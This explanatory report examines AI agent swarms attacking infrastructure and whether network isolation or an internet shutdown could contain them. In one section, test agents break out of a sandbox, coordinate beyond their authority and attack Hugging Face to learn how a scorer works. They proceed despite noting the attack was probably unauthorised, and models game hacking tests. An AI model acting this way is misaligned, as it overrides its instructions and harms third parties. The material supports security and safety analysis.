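# Infrastructure defence against highly capable AI attackers, and internet shutdown as containment

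## The scenario, the proposed remedy and the basic terms

Payments, hospitals, power grids and other essential services run on computers connected to the internet, and the owners of those computers have spent decades defending them against human intruders. In 2026 AI systems also began breaking into other organisations' computers, including some that nobody had assigned to them as targets. Security specialists and AI researchers disagree about whether existing defences could withstand many such systems working together, and about whether people could stop such an attack by cutting network connections or, at the extreme, shutting down the internet.

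On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking the industry to slow down. He had in mind an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI, a competitor, was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) quotes his fear that within 6 to 12 months "such a swarm" might be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A swarm is a group of AI agents that divide work and share information towards a common goal. A botnet is a set of hijacked computers that someone controls together without their owners' knowledge. Amodei wrote that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and would grow further if AI became more powerful without safeguards. He used this forecast to support a plan for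 slowing down. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down*, he believed that even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

A common reply is that people would just unplug the AI. The American technology broadcaster Kim Komando rejected that answer in *“We’ll just unplug it” isn’t a plan* (2026), two days after the essay appeared. "Unplugging" can mean different acts. An AI company can turn off the machines that run its own model. The owner of a computer under attack can use network isolation, which means cutting some or all of the connections between a computer or network and the rest of the world. A government might impose an internet shutdown, which is deliberate network isolation on the scale of a country or the world.

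Legislators have so far concentrated on the AI companies' own off switches. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* describes a bill, introduced by two members of the US Congress in July 2026, that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to halt them. Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch for all AI was close to impossible, and compared the idea to shutting down the internet globally. He meant the comparison as a dismissal, but a global internet shutdown is one of the remedies under discussion for a swarm that has already spread across other people's computers.

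### What the warning leaves open

Amodei worried about what a swarm could do, but gave no probability. The period he named runs from March to September 2027. The longer extract in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* shows that "such a swarm" meant one more capable than the swarm that attacked Hugging Face and misaligned to a similar degree. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. His worry therefore mainly concerns AI acting against its developers' wishes, rather than criminals using AI as a tool.

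"Taking over the entire internet" is harder to define. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, notes that Amodei gave few specifics, and quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who would first like to know what "take over" means in operational terms. The internet is a collection of separately owned networks that pass data using common rules. Vishal Misra of Columbia University says in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that it has no central switch and no single operating system for an attacker to compromise. A takeover might mean control of most of the equipment that carries traffic, control of enough devices to interrupt important services at will, or a foothold that nobody manages to remove, which is one way to read "persistent". Some of these would be far harder to achieve than others, and many of the specialists who called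 the forecast far-fetched were responding to the most literal reading.

An attack that fell far short of a literal takeover would still do serious harm. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that a larger attack like the one on Hugging Face could be a disaster without reaching the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have effects around the world. A supplier has already caused this kind of disruption by accident. In 2024 a single faulty update from a cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. Amodei's claim is therefore more useful in its modest form, that a swarm could disrupt services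 many people depend on and be hard to remove.

### What an AI agent needs in order to run

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. To produce even a short piece of text, a computer has to load the weights into memory and do a very large number of calculations with them. The most capable models need many specialised chips working together to do this. Processing hardware of this kind is called compute. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run a copy of the model, or many copies at once.

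An AI agent is a model that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* lists reading email, browsing the web, writing code and operating other programs as typical actions. *AI escaped its sandbox*, an explainer for non-programmers, describes how an agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, a tool carries it out, the result goes back to the model as text, and the model writes the next command. Every turn of the loop uses compute, so an agent that works for a week needs a week of running time on chips that somebody owns, powers and cools.

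That dependence makes the unplugging reply plausible. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, told the news agency AFP that whoever operates an agent can stop it by withdrawing its access to compute. But if someone used AI to spread malicious code that copied itself, he said, responders would have to stop all the copies at the same time, device by device. The Lithuanian site TV3.lt carried the interview in *Mokslininkai įspėja*.

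*Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the danger of superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a harsher answer. It accepts that today's strongest models run in company data centres, but argues that companies are reluctant to switch off a source of revenue and that a sufficiently capable system would conceal its plans until it had code running elsewhere. The first argument concerns how companies behave now, while the second assumes an AI system much more capable than the agents in the 2026 incidents and matters only to the extent that such a system could find somewhere else to run.

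Agents get into other people's computers through vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its setup that let an attacker do what the owner did not allow. Examples include an easily guessed password and a programming error that the software's developers have never noticed. The usual fix is a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw.

The phrase "persistent botnet" is ambiguous. Hürriyet Daily News glosses a botnet as a network of AI bots linked by malware, which does not distinguish between two arrangements. In one, the agents run in a data centre and send instructions to millions of hijacked routers, cameras and laptops, most of which are far too weak to run a large model. In the other, the agents run on the hijacked machines. Ordinary botnets cost little to run because each device runs only a small program, whereas a swarm needs models and compute, a difference that Rob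 T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, stressed to Sabin. Turning off one data centre could leave the first kind of botnet without instructions but would not affect the second.

### Breaking in, breaking out, and two things that have not happened

Rogue AI here means an AI system acting outside the control of its developer and its users. News reports in the summer of 2026 used "escape" and "going rogue" for events that had little in common. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026), by the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut, distinguishes four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Sourbut wrote in October that the first two had already happened and that the other two were hypothetical, though perhaps close.

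Breaking in means gaining access to a computer without permission. People have done it for as long as there have been networks, and Sourbut puts the worldwide damage at trillions of dollars a year, though he calls it largely manageable. Amodei's hundreds of billions would be smaller than that annual total, but damage concentrated in a few days would be much harder to absorb. Hindustan Times' *Not Skynet — yet* reports that AI agents running on Anthropic's models breached three companies during tests between April and July 2026. A testing contractor had mistakenly left the models connected to the open internet, and the invented targets happened to share their names with real firms. The models got in by basic means such as weak passwords.

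Those models had no barrier to overcome. Breaking out means getting past a barrier, usually a sandbox, which is a sealed-off virtual computer where developers run an agent so that its mistakes cannot spread. As of early August, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, the Hugging Face case was the only reported attack in which models had broken out. Within days, the research firm Frontier Security announced that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got out of a sandbox that the UK's AI Security Institute distributes for safety testing. Hindustan Times reports that Kimi K3 did not then attack anyone. Breaking in and breaking out can therefore happen separately, and the Hugging Face incident stood out because the agents did both.

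*AI escaped its sandbox* attributes much of the public confusion to readers who hear "escape" and picture a model copying itself to other servers and running there independently of its developer. The models that attacked Hugging Face instead ran commands that reached further than anyone had intended. For a full escape, a copy of the weights must reach hardware that has enough compute to run the model and that the developer cannot turn off. A system that could then keep obtaining hardware and starting new copies without human help would be capable of autonomous replication. The unplugging argument depends mostly on this step, which did not occur in any of the 2026 incidents described here.

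"Insider infiltration", by contrast, suggests an AI system working against an organisation from inside it. Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, makes the related argument that agents coordinating without authorisation could establish a lasting rogue foothold within an AI company, even if they mostly pursue short-term aims. They would not need to steal hardware, because the company would be paying for it.

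Speculation about AI attacks has already gone beyond the evidence. After disruptions at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US aviation regulator in November 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible, though he also said he was 98 per cent certain that the disruptions were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to causes such as a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

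### People who attack with AI, and AI that nobody controls

Hackers already use swarms. In the week before Amodei's essay, researchers at Google and Anthropic described state-backed and profit-seeking groups that were using them to automate attacks. Sabin reports that some of these groups moved to open models, whose weights anyone can download, when Claude's safeguards got in their way. Because people are behind these attacks, police can look for them, a government can threaten any state that backs them, and a company whose model they rent can close their account. But a human sponsor can also pay for the swarm's compute and replace it when a provider cuts it off.

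A rogue AI, by contrast, has no sponsor to arrest or bargain with. Once its developer switches it off, it has no hardware to run on unless it has already obtained some by theft, purchase or deception. Mixed cases are also possible, since a criminal might start a swarm and then lose control of it.

Some specialists reject the word "rogue". *The 'War Games' Problem*, a legal scholar's article in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that software given a goal and no stated limits will try every available route to the goal, and that talk of rogue agents lets companies off too lightly. Misra told Hürriyet Daily News that OpenAI's agents had done what their training rewarded, inside sandboxes with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the episode negligence. They have a good case about blame, and better sandboxes would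 presumably have prevented some of the incidents. But blame matters less to the owner of a server under attack. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network because of careless instructions does the same damage as one with hostile aims, and the hospital has the same few hours to respond.

### The chain of claims

Amodei's warning and the reply to it rest on five claims, each of which could fail separately:

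1. AI agents can attack at scale, finding and using vulnerabilities in many important systems at once.
2. Defences do not stop them, because owners fail to patch the flaws first and their other protections do not hold.
3. Responders do not react in time, either because they notice too late or because nobody with the authority to act does so.
4. The agents can keep running after their developer, or the company renting them compute, has tried to turn them off.
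5. Disconnection would stop them, or it would not.

The first three claims are enough for a very damaging attack, whoever is behind it. The fourth makes the damage persistent. People directing the swarm can meet this condition by paying for hardware in a place where nobody will interfere. It is hard for a rogue AI to meet, and doubts about the warning are mostly about this case.

The usefulness of disconnection depends heavily on the fourth claim. If the agents can run only in a few data centres whose owners are willing to help, the owners can switch off the machines, and cutting everyone else's connections would add disruption for little benefit. If complete copies instead sit on thousands of computers, each with its own power supply and enough compute, cutting the network would keep the copies from coordinating and reaching new victims, but each could keep running and resume the attack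 once the connections returned. Security planners would call this interruption containment, which means stopping an AI system from spreading or doing further harm. Neutralisation, the removal of every working or recoverable copy, is a separate and larger job. The case for disconnection is strongest between these two scenarios, when the agents have spread too far for their hosts to switch them off one by one but still need the network to do their work.

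Even a successful disconnection would have to do less harm than the attack it ended. Papernot made a similar point in the interview that TV3.lt carried, saying that the more institutions automate with AI, the more legitimate work stops when someone withdraws the compute. Cutting the network would also disrupt everything else that needs a connection, including the systems that defenders would use to find the remaining copies.

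## What many coordinated AI agents add to an attack

Coordinated AI agents mostly use familiar techniques. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes the novelty of the Hugging Face break-in to the attacker's speed and autonomy rather than its techniques. A swarm can also make far more attempts than a human team, at low cost, and each agent can use what the others have learned. Whether agents can attack many important systems at once depends on such advantages over a single skilled intruder.

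### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Human attackers have to choose their targets with some care, because every serious attempt uses up a specialist's time. A swarm can make thousands of attempts in parallel, so a low success rate matters less. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

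1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. With a thousand attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%, and with 3,000 it is about 95%.

Copies of one model fall short of these figures because their attempts are not independent. The copies share the same training and gaps, so a problem that one copy can't solve will often stop the rest. Suppose a model's average success rate across many targets is again 0.1%, but each attempt works 10% of the time on one target in every hundred and never works on the other 99. The chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds on a randomly chosen target is then about 1% instead of 63%, because extra attempts help only on targets where the model can succeed at all.

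Results from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw, show this kind of split. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks before July, and some may have no solution. A well-run network may likewise have no opening that a given model can find, however many copies look for one.

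Attackers can weaken the correlation by mixing different models, varying the instructions or letting each agent work for longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown that letting an agent run longer, by raising the limit on how much compute it can use, changes the difficulty of the tasks it can solve.

Correlation can also help the attacker. Computers that run the same software share its flaws, so a method that works on one may work on thousands. The internet's mixture of manufacturers and operating systems, which Misra stressed to CBS News, limits how many computers any one method works on. An attacker who would accept any hospital as a target can try them all and proceed with the few it can break into.

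### Sharing, speed, cost and copied skill

Break-ins usually take several steps, and sharing methods between agents helps more than adding agents alone. If an attack has five steps and an agent has a 10% chance of completing each, an agent working alone would complete all five once in 100,000 tries. With fifty agents working separately and trying once each, the chance that any of them finished would be 0.05%. If any agent that completes a step can pass the method to the others, so that all fifty can try the next one, the chance of completing the attack rises to about 97%. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and a step that no agent can complete would still stop all fifty.

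Speed makes the sharing more useful. Ayham Boucher, who heads AI innovation for Cornell's IT department, says in CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* that a team of human experts takes time to assemble and plan, while agents can settle on a plan very quickly. Agents can also be faster at the technical work. *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (ypyl, 2026) reports that in an AISI test, GPT-5.5 took just over ten minutes to work out how an unfamiliar program functioned, which took human experts hours.

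The cost of an attempt varies widely between models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models that anyone can download with the best models that companies keep private. One long attempt at a simulated company break-in cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being downloadable. A thousand attempts would cost between about $1,200 and $85,000, provided the attacker could find the compute. The cheapest model also got less far through the network than the others, and running it a thousand times would add little if every run stalled at the same point.

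Skill is normally the scarcest thing an attacker needs. AISI sets its hardest individual tasks at the level of people with more than ten years' experience. Each of those people has to be trained separately, whereas every copy of a model has the same skill. When developers publish a model's weights, other users get that skill too. AISI found that the best downloadable models trailed the best private ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The downloadable models' safeguards barely hindered the tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

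### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began a series of ExploitGym runs to measure how well several of its models could attack software, so it used fewer safeguards than its public products have. To pass a task, an agent had to use one specified flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access.

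Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI examining what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the incident to agents that were given tasks they could not solve. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the specified way. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found an unintended way to leave messages for one another. One posted a request for help late on 8 July. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them helped attack Hugging Face.

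The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked for the narrow purpose of searching Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted them and passed.

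The agents divided the work with some sophistication. The one that had started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget of running time. The newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Nine of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work that originated with this coordinator. The group developed its own terms for claiming, pausing or vetoing a piece of work. Some agents recruited others that had little budget left and urged them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but give the rest useful information. METR judged that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run.

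The break-in itself moved quickly:

- **10 July:** An agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board.
- **11 July, early morning:** The same agent discovered a flaw that gave access to files on a Hugging Face server. Another agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds dropped what they were doing to join in. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% took part.
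- **11 July, afternoon:** A third agent got its own commands running on Hugging Face's servers and began assigning the others to different parts of the attack.
- **12 July:** Agents gained administrator-level access in several groups of servers. At about 01:30 a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR could not find out why.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face shut out the agents that were left.

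Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's own reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. That is an average of nearly three a minute over four and a half days, counting only the actions that investigators recovered. Most of the agents had already stopped for some other reason when Hugging Face regained control, so it was not facing the swarm at full strength.

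The damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. The company had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials. OpenAI added that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and had obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. The damage was far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in Amodei's forecast, although the agents were looking for information and had no reason to break anything.

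Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, using an AI system that sorts security alerts, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal network, and they gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned of its own role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. One OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what it meant. OpenAI has since tightened its rules for alerts.

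The agents in the swarm also did not always work together. They blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Some declined to join, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. It used other AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and warned that those agents may have overstated how impressive and well coordinated the swarm was.

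### Carelessness, or something more

A good deal of evidence supports Misra and Guerrero-Saade, who blamed lax isolation and negligence. Misra also told Hürriyet Daily News that the agents communicated because their training had rewarded it. OpenAI's findings partly support this. The company trains some models to work in teams, and believes this training led to the unauthorised messaging. It also found that a training run that contributed to the main model had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating.

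The missing safeguards also mattered. OpenAI did not apply its usual monitoring of agents' written reasoning to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons.

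The tasks were another cause. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress as saying that about 200 impossible tasks had essentially triggered the incident. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the 198 that its models had never solved. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey told Stokel-Walker (2026) that the AI had cheated to do what it was asked to do and had not run amok.

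In the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), Guerrero-Saade also dismissed arguments about AI catastrophe as "sci-fi" that helps the leading companies recruit. He may be right about the companies' motives, but those motives don't change what the agents managed to do in July.

The charge of lax security also explains only part of what happened. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. They also went beyond their instructions. OpenAI had set them the goal of passing ExploitGym but told them to use only the specified flaw, and nobody had mentioned Hugging Face. Several agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, then carried on. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO" on the board, which it treated as permission.

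The victim faces the same intrusion whatever the cause. A criminal would remove the safeguards on purpose, so a test without them is a reasonable guide to what a hostile user could do with the same model. The incident is therefore better evidence about attacks that people direct than about how often a properly supervised AI would misbehave.

Like OpenAI, AISI lost control of one of its tests. It disclosed that agents in a routine evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install. Researchers told Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents.

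### What tests of hacking ability measure

AISI runs two main kinds of test. Its narrow tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, and come in four levels of difficulty. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of the expert-level tasks in spring 2026, ypyl reports. The other tests, called cyber ranges, are simulated networks that an agent has to work through from beginning to end. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a company with about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts. By July its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the best result on this range, ahead of Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

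AISI measures tasks by how long they take a human expert, and estimates the task length at which the best models succeed 80% of the time. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with the eight-month doubling time it had estimated three months earlier. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend by a wide margin. AISI cautions that the trend describes past results and does not predict future ones.

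OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra brought another large increase. The security company Irregular tested it in cooperation with OpenAI, and the tests included 226 challenges on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34.

| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
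| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-stage attacks, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion tasks | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser component and an up-to-date phone, although the browser test had one of the usual protections switched off. Its average success rate across ten multi-stage scenarios was 59%, but it succeeded at least once in nine of them, so repeated attempts eventually work on most problems of this kind. About 5% of the agents in the July attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest ran on a research model of comparable scale. A similar swarm built on GPT-6 Astra would probably be considerably more capable.

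It is less clear how the model would fare against the best-defended organisations. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one whose usual weaknesses have been closed off. Yet OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for hacking ability. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that a model can earn this rating by developing working attacks on unknown flaws across hardened systems without human help, or by carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general instruction. The results may differ because the tests used different targets and scoring rules. The rating also assumes suitable tools and access, and it doesn't include a success rate that a bank or power company could apply to itself.

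AISI's ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended network because the agent starts with a foothold inside, the designers planted vulnerabilities, and no defenders are working against the agent. Some scores also need checking, because all five models in a separate AISI study broke the rules of its hacking tests in some runs, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In other ways, the tests may understate the danger. They cap how much compute an agent can use, and they score attempts separately, so they miss whatever a group would gain by sharing its findings.

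AISI's ranges also impose no penalty for setting off an alarm, which matters a great deal for an attacker that relies on repetition. On a real network, each of a thousand failed attempts gives defenders another chance to notice the attack. Once they block a route or cancel a stolen password, the success probability p falls for every later attempt, and the 63% in the simple calculation no longer holds. GPT-6 Astra's flat score on evasion suggests that a noisy swarm would be weakest at avoiding detection, provided that someone is watching and can respond during the attack.

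## Why finding and fixing flaws may not keep pace

Removing a flaw is better than catching someone using it, but the flaw stays useful to attackers until many people have acted. Someone has to discover it and tell the software's developer, who has to write and release a patch. Every organisation that runs the software then has to test and install the patch. AI has made discovery much faster but has so far done much less to speed up the other steps.

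### From discovery to installation

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had not released the model to the public because it did not think any company had strong enough safeguards against misuse. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities by late May. Anthropic also used the model to search over 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Specialists checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical.

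Someone has to reproduce each flaw, look for an existing fix and explain the problem to the software's maintainers. By convention, the finder then keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update. The secrecy protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. The developers of OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to remote computers, have several times seen AI tools identify a flaw that a different researcher then found independently. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that they now release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

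By 22 May, developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found and Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Patches took two weeks on average, but that average can only include flaws that had already been patched. Developers also have to handle reports from other sources. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes programmes for receiving bug reports that closed because they could not clear the backlog.

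The gap looked much worse by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, 217 of them labelled "fixed". Since September the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

Those totals probably exaggerate the problem. The German site KIberblick notes in *Glasswing* (2026) that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly repairs in its own products. Some findings also need no fix. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Schneier's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) had already called the data "fishy" in June and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much of the software industry's backlog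 AI has helped clear.

Patch installation is easier to measure. Verizon's large annual study of data breaches looked at the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. SecurityWeek reports that the median time to fully patch one of these flaws rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025, while the share that organisations fixed fell from 38% to 26%. The typical organisation also had about 50% more of them to deal with. Microsoft's monthly fixes have since risen from around 100 in an average month of 2025 to nearly 1,100 in its November 2026 release, according to Hackaday.

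Attackers have meanwhile become faster. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, measures the average time between the release of a patch and the first known use of the flaw. This fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* reports about −7 days for 2025, meaning that attackers on average began using a flaw about a week before its patch was released. In 2026, a suspected Chinese espionage group used a flaw in VMware's server-management software for over two months before a fix came out.

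Publishing a patch can help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program for clues to where the flaw was. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google found at least one hacking operation that no longer needs a human to turn a newly released patch into a working attack.

Attackers exploit only a small minority of flaws. About 95,000 entered the public catalogue in 2026 up to mid-November, while CISA added only around 200 to its list of exploited flaws. Mandiant's average covers this exploited group, and an owner who patches it first can leave much of the rest until later. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* notes that Verizon's researchers blamed the growth in break-ins through unpatched flaws mainly on slow patching, with AI playing a smaller part so far. But attackers may have ignored the other flaws partly because turning each one into a working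 attack took a specialist's time. If agents greatly reduce that time, last month's list of exploited flaws will be a poorer guide to what attackers will use next.

### A worked example with assumed figures

Suppose that installation times follow an exponential distribution. This means that an unpatched system has the same chance of receiving the patch in the next hour however long it has already waited. If the mean wait is m days, the share of systems still unpatched t days after the patch comes out is:

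e^(−t/m)

If patching times follow an exponential distribution with an assumed mean of 30 days, 37% of systems are still unpatched when an exploit, a working method of attack, appears on day 30. If the exploit appears on day 1, 97% are unpatched. Reducing that share to 10% on day 1 would require a mean patching time of 1/ln 10 days, or about 10 hours.

| Assumed mean time to install | Unpatched on day 1 | Unpatched on day 7 | Unpatched on day 30 |
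|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 97% | 79% | 37% |
| 7 days | 87% | 37% | 1% |
| 1 day | 37% | 0.1% | about 0% |
| 10.4 hours | 10% | about 0% | about 0% |

Verizon's 43 days measures how long organisations took to finish patching, and many of their systems would have received the patch sooner, so the figure cannot be used directly in this formula. The example still shows why modest improvements help little against a fast attacker. Even cutting the mean from 30 days to seven, which would be a huge achievement for most organisations, lowers exposure on day 1 only from 97% to 87%.

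Leaving even 10% of computers unpatched may be too much, because an attacker that can check every machine needs only one. If an organisation has 50 computers running the flawed software, and each has an independent 10% chance of being unpatched, the formula for repeated attempts gives a 99.5% chance that at least one is unpatched. The true figure would be lower because administrators usually patch machines in batches.

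Official deadlines are moving towards this timescale. In November CISA gave US federal agencies three days to fix an OpenSSH flaw that attackers were already using. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency, now tells organisations to patch within hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Neither deadline helps when attackers have an exploit before a patch exists. Every reachable system running the software is then open to attack, and its owner has to rely on other protections, such as keeping it off the public internet.

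### Equipment that owners patch late or never

A ten-hour mean is least realistic for operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as power stations, pumps and trains. Installing a patch often means restarting the computer, and a water works may be able to do that only during planned maintenance. The equipment's manufacturer may first have to confirm that the new software still controls the pumps correctly. Some machines stay in use after their manufacturer has closed or stopped writing patches for them.

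Many were also built for conditions that have since changed. The NCSC's 2026 annual review says the energy sector has multiple old systems that were not designed to be connected to the internet. Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell told ITPro, in *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, that older operational systems may be unable to support modern security controls. At the review's launch, NCSC leaders answered several questions about internet-connected supermarket fridges that attackers had recently accessed.

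Ordinary office equipment has the same problem. The UK Parliament's research office, POST, reports that 28% of the public sector's IT in 2024 counted as "risky legacy", meaning outdated, hard to update and at high risk of attack. Equipment meant to protect a network can also become a security risk. In November 2026, the manufacturer SonicWall urged customers to replace an older generation of its firewalls immediately.

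In the worked example, every system eventually gets its patch. If instead 10% never do, and the other 90% meet the ten-hour target, 19% of systems are open to attack on day 1 and 10% still are a month later. Each new flaw in the same old software adds another way into those systems, and a patient attacker can wait for one to appear.

The NCSC recommends replacing old internet-facing systems or taking them offline. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, advises owners to assume in the meantime that an intruder may already be inside. This is sensible advice for a forgotten web server, but harder for a hospital to follow if the old computer runs a scanner that doctors need every day.

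### Shared suppliers, trusted access and common cryptography

An organisation that patches everything on time still depends on the suppliers whose software it installs. In November 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw at Optimizely, which helps companies test changes to their websites, to plant malicious code on customers' sites. The attack reached 178 organisations, including the BBC, CNN and Zoom. Hive Security reports that third parties played a part in 60% more breaches in Verizon's latest study than in the previous one.

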